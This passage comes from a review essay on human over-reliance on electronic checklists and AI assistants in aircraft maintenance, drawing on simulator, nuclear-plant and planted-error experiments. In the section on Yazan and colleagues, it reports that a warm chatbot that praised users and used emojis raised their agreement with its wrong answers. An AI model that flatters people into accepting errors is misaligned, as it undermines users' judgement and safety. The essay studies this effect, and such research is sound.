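A second model can help catch omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the narrow reports from GPT-4o mini along with the original descriptions, and asked it to flag critical omissions. It identified the missing finding in all 24 scenarios, but raised a false alert in 3 of 24 others that contained no such hazard. At that rate, 200 filter jobs without such a hazard would produce 25 false alerts.

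### Answers from the manual

A technician can also ask an assistant for the procedure itself, and the answer may omit a step. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) describes an assistant for the Cessna 172 maintenance manual that retrieves relevant material and has a language model answer from it. An organisation considering such a tool needs to know how often its answers contain a wrong step and how often they omit one, which search speed does not measure.

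The forced mapping that Gil de Avalle and colleagues measured gives some idea of the first rate, but their models were given the whole procedure. A tool that has to find the right pages first can also fail by retrieving the wrong ones. In *From Instructions to Assistance* (2026), models had to decide whether two manual pages covered the step shown in frames from an assembly video. The best model was right 59% of the time and several scored 50%, no better than chance, though the models tested were older ones.

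*StepBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often assistants miss omitted steps. Models must recover the missing step in each of 6,885 procedures, but the test marks where the step is missing. A model could do well on it and still give a technician four of five steps without detecting the omission.

### How many alerts are real

Omissions are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Take 200 filter jobs, which make 1,000 steps. At the earlier invented rate of one omission in 50 jobs, they contain 4 omissions and 996 steps done correctly. Suppose that the assistant has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2%:

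- real alerts: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6
- false alerts: 996 × 0.02 = 19.9

Of about 23.5 alerts, 15% are real. The table varies the two rates.

| Miss rate | False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Omissions with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3.6 | 49.8 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2% | 3.6 | 19.9 | 15% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 64% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 58% | 1.2 |

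With the 2% false alarm rate, a technician would learn that most alerts are wrong, but ignoring them would be a mistake. A step with an alert has a 15% chance of having been omitted, nearly 40 times the average of 0.4%. That easily justifies a look if the housing is still accessible.

A technician would also learn to trust the assistant when it gives no alert. Of roughly 976 steps without an alert, an average of 0.4 would involve an omission, so the assistant is right about 99.96% of them. But a broken assistant that never gave an alert would be right 99.6% of the time, because technicians seldom omit steps. The assistant's accuracy when it gives no alert is therefore mostly due to the technicians' own care.

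She would learn as little about the miss rate from alerts as from a clean record. The miss rate triples between the last two rows of the table, but the number of alerts she would see over 200 jobs would fall by less than one, and the share of alerts that are real would hardly change.

The misses may also be concentrated in one step. If seals account for one omission in five, an average miss rate of 10% could mean that the assistant overlooks half of the missing seals and catches all the other omissions. A technician who saw it catch several forgotten wires would then learn nothing about how well it catches missing seals.

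## Experiments with electronic checklists and computer-based procedures

Tests on recordings can show how many omissions an assistant misses, but not how technicians behave when they use one. The longest record of such behavior comes from experiments with electronic checklists and computer-based procedures, the precursors of AI assistants. These tools track steps by fixed rules, and researchers tested most of them before 2025. Unlike language-model guidance, they don't invent steps, so participants rarely received a wrong instruction. The experiments' strength is that most participants were airline pilots or nuclear plant staff doing realistic versions of their own jobs.

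### Acknowledging each item, or letting the software do it

*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compares two electronic designs with a paper checklist in a NASA flight simulator. Twelve two-pilot crews from one US airline flew a routine trip of four short legs, with four crews using each kind of checklist. *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications* (Segal, 1994) analyses videos of the same flights and describes the designs in detail.

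Both electronic versions could sense the state of about 70% of the items, such as the position of the flaps. With the manual version, the software checked an item against the aircraft only after a pilot touched it to declare it done. If the flaps were set, the list moved on; otherwise, the item turned amber. With the automatic version, the software checked the whole list as soon as a pilot opened it and showed every completed item in green. The pilots had to deal only with the remaining items, which were either incomplete or had no sensor, such as notifying the cabin.

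On the filter job, the manual design would have the technician tap "torque done" and then show her whether the wrench's reading matched. The automatic design would show the step in green before she had looked at anything, so any check she made would come after she had seen the system's answer.

Degani and Palmer reported evidence of a "potential down-side" to a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring. Ockerman and Pritchett (2000) summarise the NASA work more bluntly in *A Review and Reappraisal of Task Guidance*, saying that crews tended to depend on the automation instead of making their own checks, and that the more automated the checklist was, the more likely they were to miss important items.

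In the best-documented example, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) used an emergency on the last leg to study the crews' decisions. Just after take-off, an engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds. Both engines had lost power, apparently after hitting birds, and the right one produced very little thrust. The analysis counted leaving both engines running as the correct response, but half of the crews shut down the left engine, the better of the two.

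| Checklist | Crews that shut down the left engine | Observer's rating of checklist use, procedures and aircraft handling (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 4 | 3.7 |
| Electronic, manual | 2 of 4 | 3.6 |
| Electronic, automatic | 3 of 4 | 4.2 |

One of the three automatic crews that shut down the engine restarted it at once, and all twelve crews landed safely. Errors rose with automation, but chance could easily produce that pattern in groups of four. If six of the twelve crews would have shut down the engine whichever checklist they used, a random split would put at most one of those six in the paper group 27% of the time. Segal also points out that the original analysis included no rigorous statistics.

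The ratings in the last column suggest the opposite. They came from an experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit and could see which checklist each crew had. Two former captains later scored the videos, but this did not settle the matter because they gave almost everyone 3 out of 5 and their scores did not agree. Both results could be right, since the observer rated general conduct over the flight, while the engine shutdown was a single decision. A crew with an automatic checklist may work smoothly and still make a bad decision. A supervisor who judged technicians by how smoothly they worked could likewise overlook their bad decisions.

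Mosier and colleagues attribute the shutdowns to a lack of information. Crews discussed fewer pieces of information as the checklist became more automatic, and the crews that left both engines running discussed more about the state of the aircraft. If they are right, an automatic checklist encourages people to rely on the state it shows instead of looking at the system itself. This would be reduced checking rather than over-reliance, because nothing in Segal's account suggests that the checklist was wrong. Mosier and colleagues found a similar problem when crews did steps from memory, so a technician who knows the filter job by heart may gather as little information as one whose tablet gathers it for her.

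Manual acknowledgement also affected the other pilot. In nine of the twelve crews, one pilot looked across at the checklist screen more often than chance would predict just after the other had touched it. The pilots flying the aircraft looked across most when their colleagues had the manual version. They seem to have learned from the touch that something was happening and where to look. Two technicians on one job might benefit in the same way, but a technician working alone would not.

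The manual design also had drawbacks. Crews using it took longer over routine checklists than crews with the automatic version, and in the emergency the observer rated them lowest for awareness of the situation and for how they shared the work. The automatic design removed the acknowledgements, and with them a prompt to check, but the pilots handling the checklist spent about as long touching the screen with either version, probably because they were mostly opening pages and working through menus.

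### Barcodes and the tank level

Two experiments at US nuclear plants are closer to maintenance. For *Computer–Based Procedures for Nuclear Power Plant Field Workers*, Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2013) built a procedure for a pocket-sized touchscreen to meet requirements they had identified in an earlier study. It had the usual functions of a computer-based procedure and also did calculations for the worker. Each participant did the same job twice, once with the device and once with paper, and the researchers varied which came first.

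In the first experiment, 13 plant staff, including electricians, mechanics and instrument technicians, disconnected a circuit breaker in a training laboratory. They took an average of 447 seconds with the digital procedure and 332 seconds with the paper one. Nobody deviated from the procedure in either format, probably because the task was too easy, so the experiment could not show whether the software prevented errors.

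The second experiment used a harder job at another plant. Nine equipment operators and a training manager started up a water system, following a procedure with many conditional steps and branches. They took 1,724 seconds with the digital procedure and 1,231 with paper. Because of a faulty valve, they had to act out one part of the job without touching the equipment in both versions.

The researchers counted a deviation as recovered if the operator walked to the wrong component but then found the right one, and as non-recovered if he left out an action or took the wrong one and never corrected it. Operators made more recovered deviations and fewer non-recovered ones with the digital procedure. The result was marginal (*p* = 0.052), and the test seems to have covered both procedures and both kinds of deviation at once. It is therefore weak evidence of a difference in uncorrected errors, the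 comparison that matters most.

The most common uncorrected error has a clear explanation, which makes the benefit more believable than the *p*-value alone would. One step of the procedure required operators to verify the level in a tank. They were standing at a controller of a type that most of them had not used since training, and it displayed the set-point, the level that the controller was meant to maintain. Many operators mistook this number for the actual level, considered the step done and never went to the tank.

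The digital procedure required operators to scan a barcode on the tank before they could continue. An operator who scanned the controller instead got a warning that he was at the wrong component, and could then go to the right one. The software did not measure the level, but the scan requirement made the operator go where he could read it. Automatic sensing, by contrast, gives people a reason to stay away.

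An operator who had scanned the tank's barcode could still misread its gauge or not look at it. On the filter job, a barcode on the housing would stop the technician from working on the wrong engine and would bring her within sight of the wire, but it wouldn't ensure that she looked at it.

Le Blanc and Oxstrand never made the software fail, so their experiments show a benefit but cannot measure complacency. An operator who had stopped reading labels and scanned whatever was in front of him until the device accepted it would have done as well as one who read every label. The researchers could have detected the difference by swapping two barcodes and counting how many operators noticed. They would also have needed operators who had used the device for months, since half an hour of training is too short for anyone to learn to trust it without checking.

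The digital procedure took 35% longer than the paper one in the first experiment and 40% longer in the second, which may also matter. Some of the extra time must come from unfamiliarity, because most participants had used paper for years, and in the first experiment they kept stopping to comment on the software. But Le Blanc and Oxstrand could not rule out that the digital procedure would stay slower even with practice, and the laboratory later tried its software at working plants. If scanning remains slow, technicians short of time will look for ways around it, such as keeping a copy of the barcode in a pocket.

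Eight of the ten participants in the second experiment still preferred the software to paper, and everyone in both experiments liked having irrelevant steps hidden. The most common complaint in the first experiment was about not being able to look ahead, even though the device had an overview and a preview of coming steps, and the trainers had pointed these out. Workers using a paper procedure see the next few steps automatically, but these participants had to remember that the preview existed. Adding a preview is therefore not enough to preserve the habit of reading ahead.

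In *Computer-Based Procedures for Field Workers*, Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Bly (2013) report a third study, a usability test on a mock-up of pipes and valves with no paper version for comparison. They did not settle which steps should require a scan, or how to guide workers automatically while keeping them engaged. If the software moves workers between procedures without showing the change, the work may go faster, but they lose cues about where they are in the job.

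### The accidents that better checklists might have prevented

The case for electronic checklists rests mainly on accidents that happened without them. In Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 airliner were distracted while taxiing and skipped the checklist that included setting the flaps. They went on to the next list, which did not mention flaps. The take-off warning system, which should have alerted them, did not work. The aircraft crashed just after take-off, killing 154 people on board and two others.

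Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, argues that the electronic checklist on Boeing's 777 would very probably have prevented this. It always displays the next list in the normal sequence, so the crew would have seen the skipped list, with the flaps marked as incomplete. Like NASA's automatic version, the 777 checklist turns sensed items green by itself.

Boorman, who worked for Boeing, extended this reasoning to 81 accidents between 1978 and 2001. For each, two analysts estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error, *P*ₑ, and the probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident, *P*ᵥ. They multiplied the two probabilities and added up the results across all the accidents. An accident with *P*ₑ = 0.6 and *P*ᵥ = 0.5 would count as 0.3 of an accident prevented.

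| Type of electronic checklist | Estimated accidents prevented | Share of the 81 |
|---|---|---|
| No sensors or link to the aircraft's warnings | 8.3 | 10% |
| The 777 design, with both | 15.2 | 19% |
| The 777 design plus an alert for unfinished take-off and landing lists | 19.5 | 24% |

The simplest version most resembles a maintenance tablet on which technicians tick off steps. It keeps the user's place and makes skipped items obvious, and by this estimate it would provide over half of the 777 design's benefit without any sensors. The rest comes from the sensors and the automatic selection of the right checklist after a warning, so the estimate does not show how much the sensors add by themselves.

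Boorman acknowledges that the analysts worked for Boeing and were "not unbiased", that some accident reports were incomplete, and that nobody had tested the probability estimates by experiment. A deeper problem is that the method could only find benefits, because the analysts started from accidents that had happened and asked whether an electronic checklist would have prevented them. The total could not include accidents that such a checklist might cause because a crew trusted a green line and did not look at the switch.

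The method also dealt mainly with errors unlike those in the engine shutdowns. Boorman's analysts looked for skipped items, skipped lists and wrong switches, which software can detect by fixed rules. The NASA crews misjudged which engine to keep, and they could not have learned from any checklist item that they had gathered too little information. An electronic checklist could therefore prevent many omissions and still make people less curious about the state of the machine. In maintenance, it might ensure that all technicians fit the locking wire but make them less likely to notice a crack in the bracket next to it.

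### When the software carries out the steps

Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) went further in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, testing a checklist that could carry out steps itself. At the Delft University of Technology, 12 airline pilots dealt with an electrical failure and a hydraulic failure in a simulator. Six used a copy of the Boeing 787's checklist. The other six pressed a button, and the software carried out the steps that it could both perform and sense. It left irreversible steps, and those that required both pilots' agreement, to the crew. The normal view hid completed automatic steps, but the pilots could open the full list.

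The median time spent on checklists fell by 31% for the electrical failure and 42% for the hydraulic one. Pilots with the automated version also took about half as long to choose where to land. The two groups made much the same choices and overlooked much the same things. After the electrical failure, the checklist didn't prompt pilots to consider whether the aircraft was still authorised to fly the kind of approach available at the nearest airport, and no pilot in either group did.

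The experiment found no significant difference in workload or in the pilots' awareness of the situation, but with six people in each group, this is weak evidence that there was none. Median awareness scores were lower with the automated checklist in both scenarios (15.0 against 18.5, and 16.5 against 21.0). The pilots who used the automated checklist also had less experience, averaging 6,800 flying hours against 10,150 for the others.

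Linskens and colleagues deliberately left complacency and automation bias out of the study. They also did not measure accuracy, reasoning that both checklists would register as complete only once every step was correct. That is reasonable for comparing speed, but it assumes that the software's criteria for a correct step are right, and a study of over-reliance would have to question that assumption.

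All the pilots who used the automated version said they wanted more feedback about what it had done, and some seem to have looked over the panels to find out. Linskens and colleagues suggest that better feedback could save the time spent checking the panels. It probably could, but the pilots would then be reading the software's report of the switches instead of looking at the switches. If the software had wrongly recorded a switch as moved, its report would repeat the error.

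Few maintenance steps could work this way, because a tablet can't do physical tasks such as fitting a seal. The nearest equivalent is an assistant that fills in the paperwork by recording the torque reading, part number and completion time. This saves the technician several entries, but it also removes the occasion each entry gave them to look at the wrench or the part.

### Mechanics, inspectors and the checks that are not on the list

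Tests with aircraft mechanics are scarcer, and most of them measured speed or opinion. Ockerman and Pritchett describe one in which researchers rewrote paper instructions for aircraft inspectors according to guidelines on layout and wording, then made an electronic version using the same guidelines. Inspectors rated the electronic version much higher than the original paper, but only slightly higher than the rewritten paper. Much of the appeal of a new digital procedure may therefore come from better layout and wording. An experiment that compares a well-designed procedure on a tablet with an old paper task card can't separate the effect of these edits from the effect of the tablet.

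In another case, a wearable computer for inspecting military tanks made inspections faster and let one person do the work of two. It also removed the second person, who might have noticed what the first one missed. An organisation that introduces an assistant and cuts the crew at the same time has to weigh that loss against any errors the software prevents.

Augmented reality, in which a headset adds computer images to the wearer's view, might suit jobs with many similar steps. *Maintenance Human Factors to Support Risk-Based Decision Making and Maintenance Safety Culture*, a set of slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 2022 trial with Boeing and United Airlines. Experienced technicians used a headset while lubricating the main landing gear of a Boeing 777, a job that takes about four hours and involves more than 160 fittings on each side. The headset showed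 a three-dimensional model with the status of the fittings in colour. The trial measured usability, comfort and safety concerns, but not missed fittings. One technician remarked that trip hazards might be harder to see. The slides predate a comparison with traditional instructions that the FAA and Boeing had scheduled for December 2022.

The study most relevant to over-reliance in inspection is a small one by Ockerman and Pritchett on the walk-round that private pilots make before a flight. Five pilots inspected the aircraft from memory, as many do in practice, and ten followed the manufacturer's checklist on a wearable computer. The checklist was correct but not very detailed, and it omitted some parts that a careful pilot would examine.

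The pilots with the computer made few or no checks beyond those on the list. Nine of the ten said they had inspected the aircraft differently from usual, and one found it "easier to follow the system than to think about what normally is done". The computer could not sense anything and gave no warnings, so these pilots had no reason to think it was monitoring the aircraft. Displaying a list was apparently enough to narrow what they looked at.

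The study compared using the computer with working from memory, not with using paper, so a printed list might have had the same effect. It also had too few pilots for most of the differences to reach statistical significance. Even so, the finding fits a field study of military jet inspections that Ockerman and Pritchett cite, in which inspectors with a wearable computer followed the instructions more closely than those with paper and did better work. The instructions in that study were thorough and suited the job. People who follow a procedure more closely benefit more from its contents, but they also become more dependent on it being complete.

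## Experiments with AI guidance that contains errors

Participants in the checklist experiments rarely received a wrong instruction, so the results reveal little about how people respond to false guidance. Language models sometimes give false answers, and in several recent experiments researchers planted errors in the models' answers but left participants a way to check them. The one closest to maintenance is a small experiment on a physical machine in Graz, Austria.

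### Three wrong instructions beside a correct manual

For the master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (University of Vienna), Rejc (2026) had 18 people operate a laboratory rig that mixes coloured water using pumps, vessels and sensors. The participants were volunteers from mailing lists and social media rather than technicians, and none had used the rig before. Each wore an augmented-reality headset that displayed the manual, a chat window and markers on the parts of the rig. They could ask a language-model assistant for instructions, and it replied in text and speech.

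All participants did three tasks in the same order. The assistant was wrong on three of the 16 substeps in the first task and right on every substep in the other two, which had 18 and 16. The manual was correct throughout, and the relevant page appeared next to the chat window when the assistant answered, so participants could check the answer with little more than a glance. Rejc told them about the errors only at the end.

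| Correct manual | Assistant's version |
|---|---|
| Fill the larger vessel with plain water | Fill the smaller vessel with plain water |
| Put the lid on, then insert the sensors | Insert the sensors, then put the lid on |
| Use the switch for pump 4 for the water | Use the switch for pump 3 |

The wrong pump number, like a wrong torque figure, looks sensible until someone checks it against the manual or the machine. The error about the vessels should have been easier to spot, because the advice probably contradicted itself. The altered text behind the assistant's answers also included an instruction to fill the smaller vessel with red water.

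Eleven of the 18 participants followed at least one wrong instruction, and four followed all three. Together, they followed 21 of the 54 wrong instructions, or 39%. With so few participants, the share of similar volunteers who would follow at least one could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 83%.

The 11 people who followed wrong instructions completed 69% of the first task's substeps correctly, against 94% for the other seven. The wrong instructions they followed, an average of 1.9 per person, made up 12% of the substeps and account for about half of this gap. They also got about three other substeps wrong, compared with about one for the other seven. Some of these extra mistakes may have resulted from the planted ones. But the 11 also did worse in the later tasks, when the assistant was always right (89% against 96%, then 77% against 88%). They may have been less careful or less skilled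 to begin with. If so, that partly explains why they followed the wrong instructions.

The experiment also had no group that did the first task with an accurate assistant or without one. Two earlier groups of 18 had done so, but Rejc compared their trust, workload and gaze, not their mistakes. Some participants might have put the lid on last even without advice.

### Whether trust led people to follow the errors

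Participants rated their trust in the assistant before the first task and after each one, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Group | Before | After the faulty task | After the first accurate task | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed at least one wrong instruction (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

People who trusted the assistant more after the faulty task had followed more of its wrong instructions (rank correlation 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings). In a regression with trust as the only predictor, each extra point of trust was associated with following 2.2 times as many wrong instructions. Rejc concludes that people who trust an AI system more may be more vulnerable to its errors.

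The timing of the ratings also allows the opposite explanation, that noticing the errors lowered people's trust. Someone who noticed that the assistant had named the wrong pump had a good reason to lower her rating. The table fits this explanation at least as well. The two groups started 0.16 points apart and were 0.75 points apart after the errors, mainly because trust fell among the people who had followed none of them. If trust had led people to follow the errors, the groups should have differed more at the start.

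Both explanations are uncertain. The first questionnaire may have missed a real difference in initial trust, because the answers to it were not very consistent with one another. The difference between the groups in how far trust fell was not statistically significant either (*p* = 0.13).

Rejc's fullest regression added workload, experience and other measures, for a total of seven predictors and 18 people. None of the predictors was significant. The estimate for trust rose to 4.1 times as many wrong instructions per point of trust, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 21. This range is consistent with either no effect or a very large one, so the regression neither supports nor refutes the causal claim.

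Eye tracking recorded what people looked at while they worked, which might avoid the timing problem. Higher trust was associated with less time looking at the manual (a rank correlation of −0.33) and more time looking at the chat window. But the analysis seems to have treated each person's three tasks as independent observations, and the link between trust and time spent looking at the manual was not significant within any single task.

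Gaze was almost unrelated to whether people followed the wrong instructions. In the faulty task, the 11 who followed them looked at the manual for 333 seconds on average, and the others for 289 seconds, so there is no sign that the 11 simply ignored it. But total viewing time is a poor measure of verification, because it doesn't show whether someone read the right line before acting.

The errors may even have led people to consult the manual more. Participants in one of the earlier groups, which had an accurate assistant, spent an average of 151 seconds looking at the manual during the first task and 224 seconds looking at the chat window. With the faulty assistant, the averages were 316 and 336 seconds. The two groups were different people tested months apart, but the increase would be expected if some participants had become suspicious of the faulty assistant.

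Workload does not explain who followed the errors, since the two groups rated the faulty task as about equally demanding (8.5 and 8.1 on a 20-point scale). This is not a strong test of the attention explanation, though, because nobody had a second task to do at the same time.

People's general opinion of language models hardly changed during the experiment and was not significantly related to how many errors they followed, although the questionnaire was not very reliable. In another augmented-reality study, *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of text from chatbots, but they did not express similar doubts about instructions in the headset, which they described as part of the physical task. A technician who says she never trusts chatbots may therefore still accept an instruction shown in a headset.

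### Who checks, and against what

In a much larger experiment, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions online, each displayed with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further or consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

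Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. 82 people visited at least one ordinary web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 visited none for any question. People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions. As in the Graz experiment, people filled in the trust questionnaire after seeing the errors, so their answers may partly reflect what they had found out.

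The chatbot's manner also affected how often participants agreed with its wrong answers. Half of the participants had a neutral chatbot and the rest had a warm one, which praised the question and used emojis. Yazan and colleagues' statistical model implies that an otherwise average participant had about a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and a 53% chance with the warm one. Warmth had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, perhaps because a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong answers.

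Visiting more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search could easily turn up the same mistake. Technicians can check an approved manual instead, so this experiment probably understates how much checking would help them.

Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI system, since people who did so more often were more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AI systems more than usual. People who seek another opinion may therefore be more accurate for reasons other than the opinion itself. In a hangar, a second assistant might also share the first one's faults, for example by giving the same wrong torque value from the same outdated manual.

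For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people from two universities to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. Participants worked with a language model that gave them planted misinformation, and they could also use a search engine. The researchers logged mouse and keyboard activity and measured over-reliance by how far the false information influenced each person's final answers.

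The people who over-relied least read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted from the model. Skipping that first reading, copying whole sections and repeatedly returning to the model's answers were more typical of those who over-relied most. A technician may also skip the first reading if her tablet shows one step at a time. The link between copying and over-reliance is less informative, because pasting a false passage directly puts it in the final answer.

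Some people doubted a false answer, asked the model that had given it, and then accepted it anyway. A technician who asks the assistant whether 35 newton metres is correct has not verified the figure, because even a confident reply comes from the same source as the figure itself.

Liu and colleagues made reliance more likely by setting time limits that people would need the model's help to meet, instructing them to use it, and warning that their pay might be reduced if they did not take the experiment seriously. The time limits resemble the pressure of a short turnaround, but they make it hard to say how the same people would behave with time to spare.

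People who see two sources disagree may not consistently follow either one. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars* (de Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues, 2026), two versions of the same adviser appeared side by side in mixed reality and contradicted each other on some steps. Participants switched between them, and avatar style had no detectable effect on their trust. They had no obvious reason to prefer either adviser, but in maintenance the approved manual takes precedence, so a technician who notices a conflict should know to follow it.

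### Looking without noticing

A technician can look at evidence that contradicts an aid's diagnosis and still miss the conflict. The best demonstration, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), predates language models. The researchers trained engineering students to find and repair faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check the diagnosis before ordering a repair by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. They were warned that the aid was not perfect and told to check its diagnoses.

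In the first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. One version gave only a diagnosis, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student had approved them. After 18 correct diagnoses in the main session, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed it, and the rates for the three versions did not differ significantly. Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault's difficulty alone does not explain the errors.

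Of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair, seven had not looked at all the readings they needed, while the other 11 had opened every one. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent their usual time.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. This time 11 of 88 students accepted it:

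- Six had not made all the necessary checks.
- Four had made them but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was in fact much too low.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings. The numbers are small, and failing to recall a reading doesn't quite prove that someone failed to notice it. But together with the timing in the first experiment, this result suggests that some people carry out a check as a routine and take in very little.

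A technician who made this lapse would open the manual to the torque page, see 25, and still set the wrench to 35 as the assistant had said. An employer who counted how often she opened the page would think she was careful. The same lapse may explain why the participants in Graz who followed wrong instructions had looked at the manual for as long as the others.

Over time, students looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 94% of the essential ones, which was a sensible way to save effort. They completed fewer of the essential checks when checking took more work, with 98% completed for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex. The shortfall on complex faults was greatest in the group whose aid carried out the repair actions. Most students in that group looked at the readings but tended to skip the part of the check that required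 them to operate the system and watch what happened. In maintenance, the equivalent might be reading a seal's part number on the screen but not reopening the housing to see whether the seal is there.

Professionals also make such errors. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though the aircraft's movements contradicted it. Pilots made better decisions with an aid than without one when its advice was right, but worse decisions when it was wrong.

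The life-support aid was still useful overall. Students who had it diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, while those without it averaged about 91%. If the aid is wrong in a fraction *f* of cases, the expected accuracy with it is roughly:

(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × 0.57 = 1 − 0.43*f*

This falls to 0.91 when *f* is about 0.21. On these figures, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before students did as well without it. People would probably check more carefully if it failed that often, so the true break-even rate could be higher. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are in maintenance.

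### How trust changes after an error

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues also tracked trust over time. Half of the 88 students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. The aid then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

The researchers tracked trust in the two groups that had 20 correct diagnoses. In the group that saw no failure until the end, trust rose at first and then dropped sharply after the wrong diagnosis. In the group that saw an early failure, trust also dropped sharply, then recovered slowly. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single wrong one, and trust never reached the level the late-failure group had before its failure.

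Students who had seen the early failure made 97% of the essential checks, against 92% in the other group, and the difference persisted even as their trust recovered. The effect of the failure would have seemed to be wearing off if only trust had been measured. Across all four groups, two of the 44 students who had already seen a failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. These results are one reason to let trainees see an assistant fail.

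Students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Six of 44 did so after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 did so after 20. This goes against the idea that complacency steadily grows while an aid works well, but the longer session lasted only two hours, and a technician might use the same assistant for years.

In Graz, trust did not recover at all over two tasks with accurate guidance, totalling 34 substeps. This may be partly because participants had met three errors instead of one. They may also have had less evidence that the assistant had become reliable than students in the life-support simulation, who saw a warning light turn green after each correct repair, confirming that the aid had been right.

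The errors may not have caused all of the low trust in Graz. After the first task, average trust was 2.63 in the group with the faulty assistant and 3.51 in the earlier group with an accurate one. But the earlier group also started with higher trust (3.48, against 3.08 for the faulty-assistant group), which could account for nearly half of the gap.

The warning light also stayed red after a wrong repair, so even students who had believed the aid soon learned that it had been wrong. Rejc's participants had no such signal, and those who followed the wrong instructions lost little trust. Most maintenance errors probably give no immediate signal either. A technician may never hear that a housing she left without wire came loose weeks later, so she has no reason to check more carefully next time.

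## Experiments on silent aids, reminders and second checks

A technician can compare a wrong instruction with the manual. When an assistant fails to flag an omitted step, nothing appears on the screen, so she has to think of checking for herself. Researchers study this situation by having an aid stay silent about a problem and counting how many people find it anyway.

### Events that the aid did not announce

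In the simulated flying task described earlier, from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students made eight flights of just over eight minutes each. When a gauge moved into its red zone, it stayed there for ten seconds unless the student pressed a button. Students with the aid detected 59% of the six events it failed to announce, and students without it detected 97%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

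According to the article's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the silent events. But in Skitka's report to NASA, on the 88 events where the aid gave correct information, students with the aid responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for those without it. Scoring also differed on the silent events, where any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong one. The 97% figure therefore overstates how well students monitored without the aid. The comparison between the two groups is still fair, because the same rule applied to both.

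Students who agreed after the flights that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map had missed more of the silent events (a correlation of 0.44). They may have been describing what they had just done, so the correlation doesn't show that the attitude came first.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other shared the monitoring and did multiplication problems. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events, and having a partner made no significant difference. Training people to verify the aid's directives did not help with these events either, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each directive. The prompt appeared only when the aid issued a directive, so it could never appear when the aid was silent. A maintenance tablet that attaches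 "check this yourself" to its warnings would likewise show no reminder when it failed to give a warning.

Even a less reliable aid can cause such misses. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

### Reminders and the interrupted job

*Prospective memory* is remembering to do something later. The technician on the filter job might need it twice, to do the second leak check and, if a colleague interrupts her before she fits the wire, to go back and fit it. She will be thinking about something else both times, and the unlocked housing looks much like a locked one from a few steps away.

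*Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) reports four online experiments in which 1,196 people held intentions in mind for brief periods and could create reminders. The reminders improved performance. Scores on the task also weakly predicted whether people carried out a real intention up to a week later. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), concludes that storing intentions outside one's head is highly effective, and *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) reports that it reduces memory errors in some laboratory tasks by a factor of ten or more.

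Reminders also help with timed tasks. In *Strategic reminder setting for time-based intentions* (2025), people had to act after 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and reminders reduced both missed actions and actions at the wrong moment. Accuracy improved more at the longer delays. Reminders might also help with a leak check due in ten minutes, but that delay is much longer than those tested.

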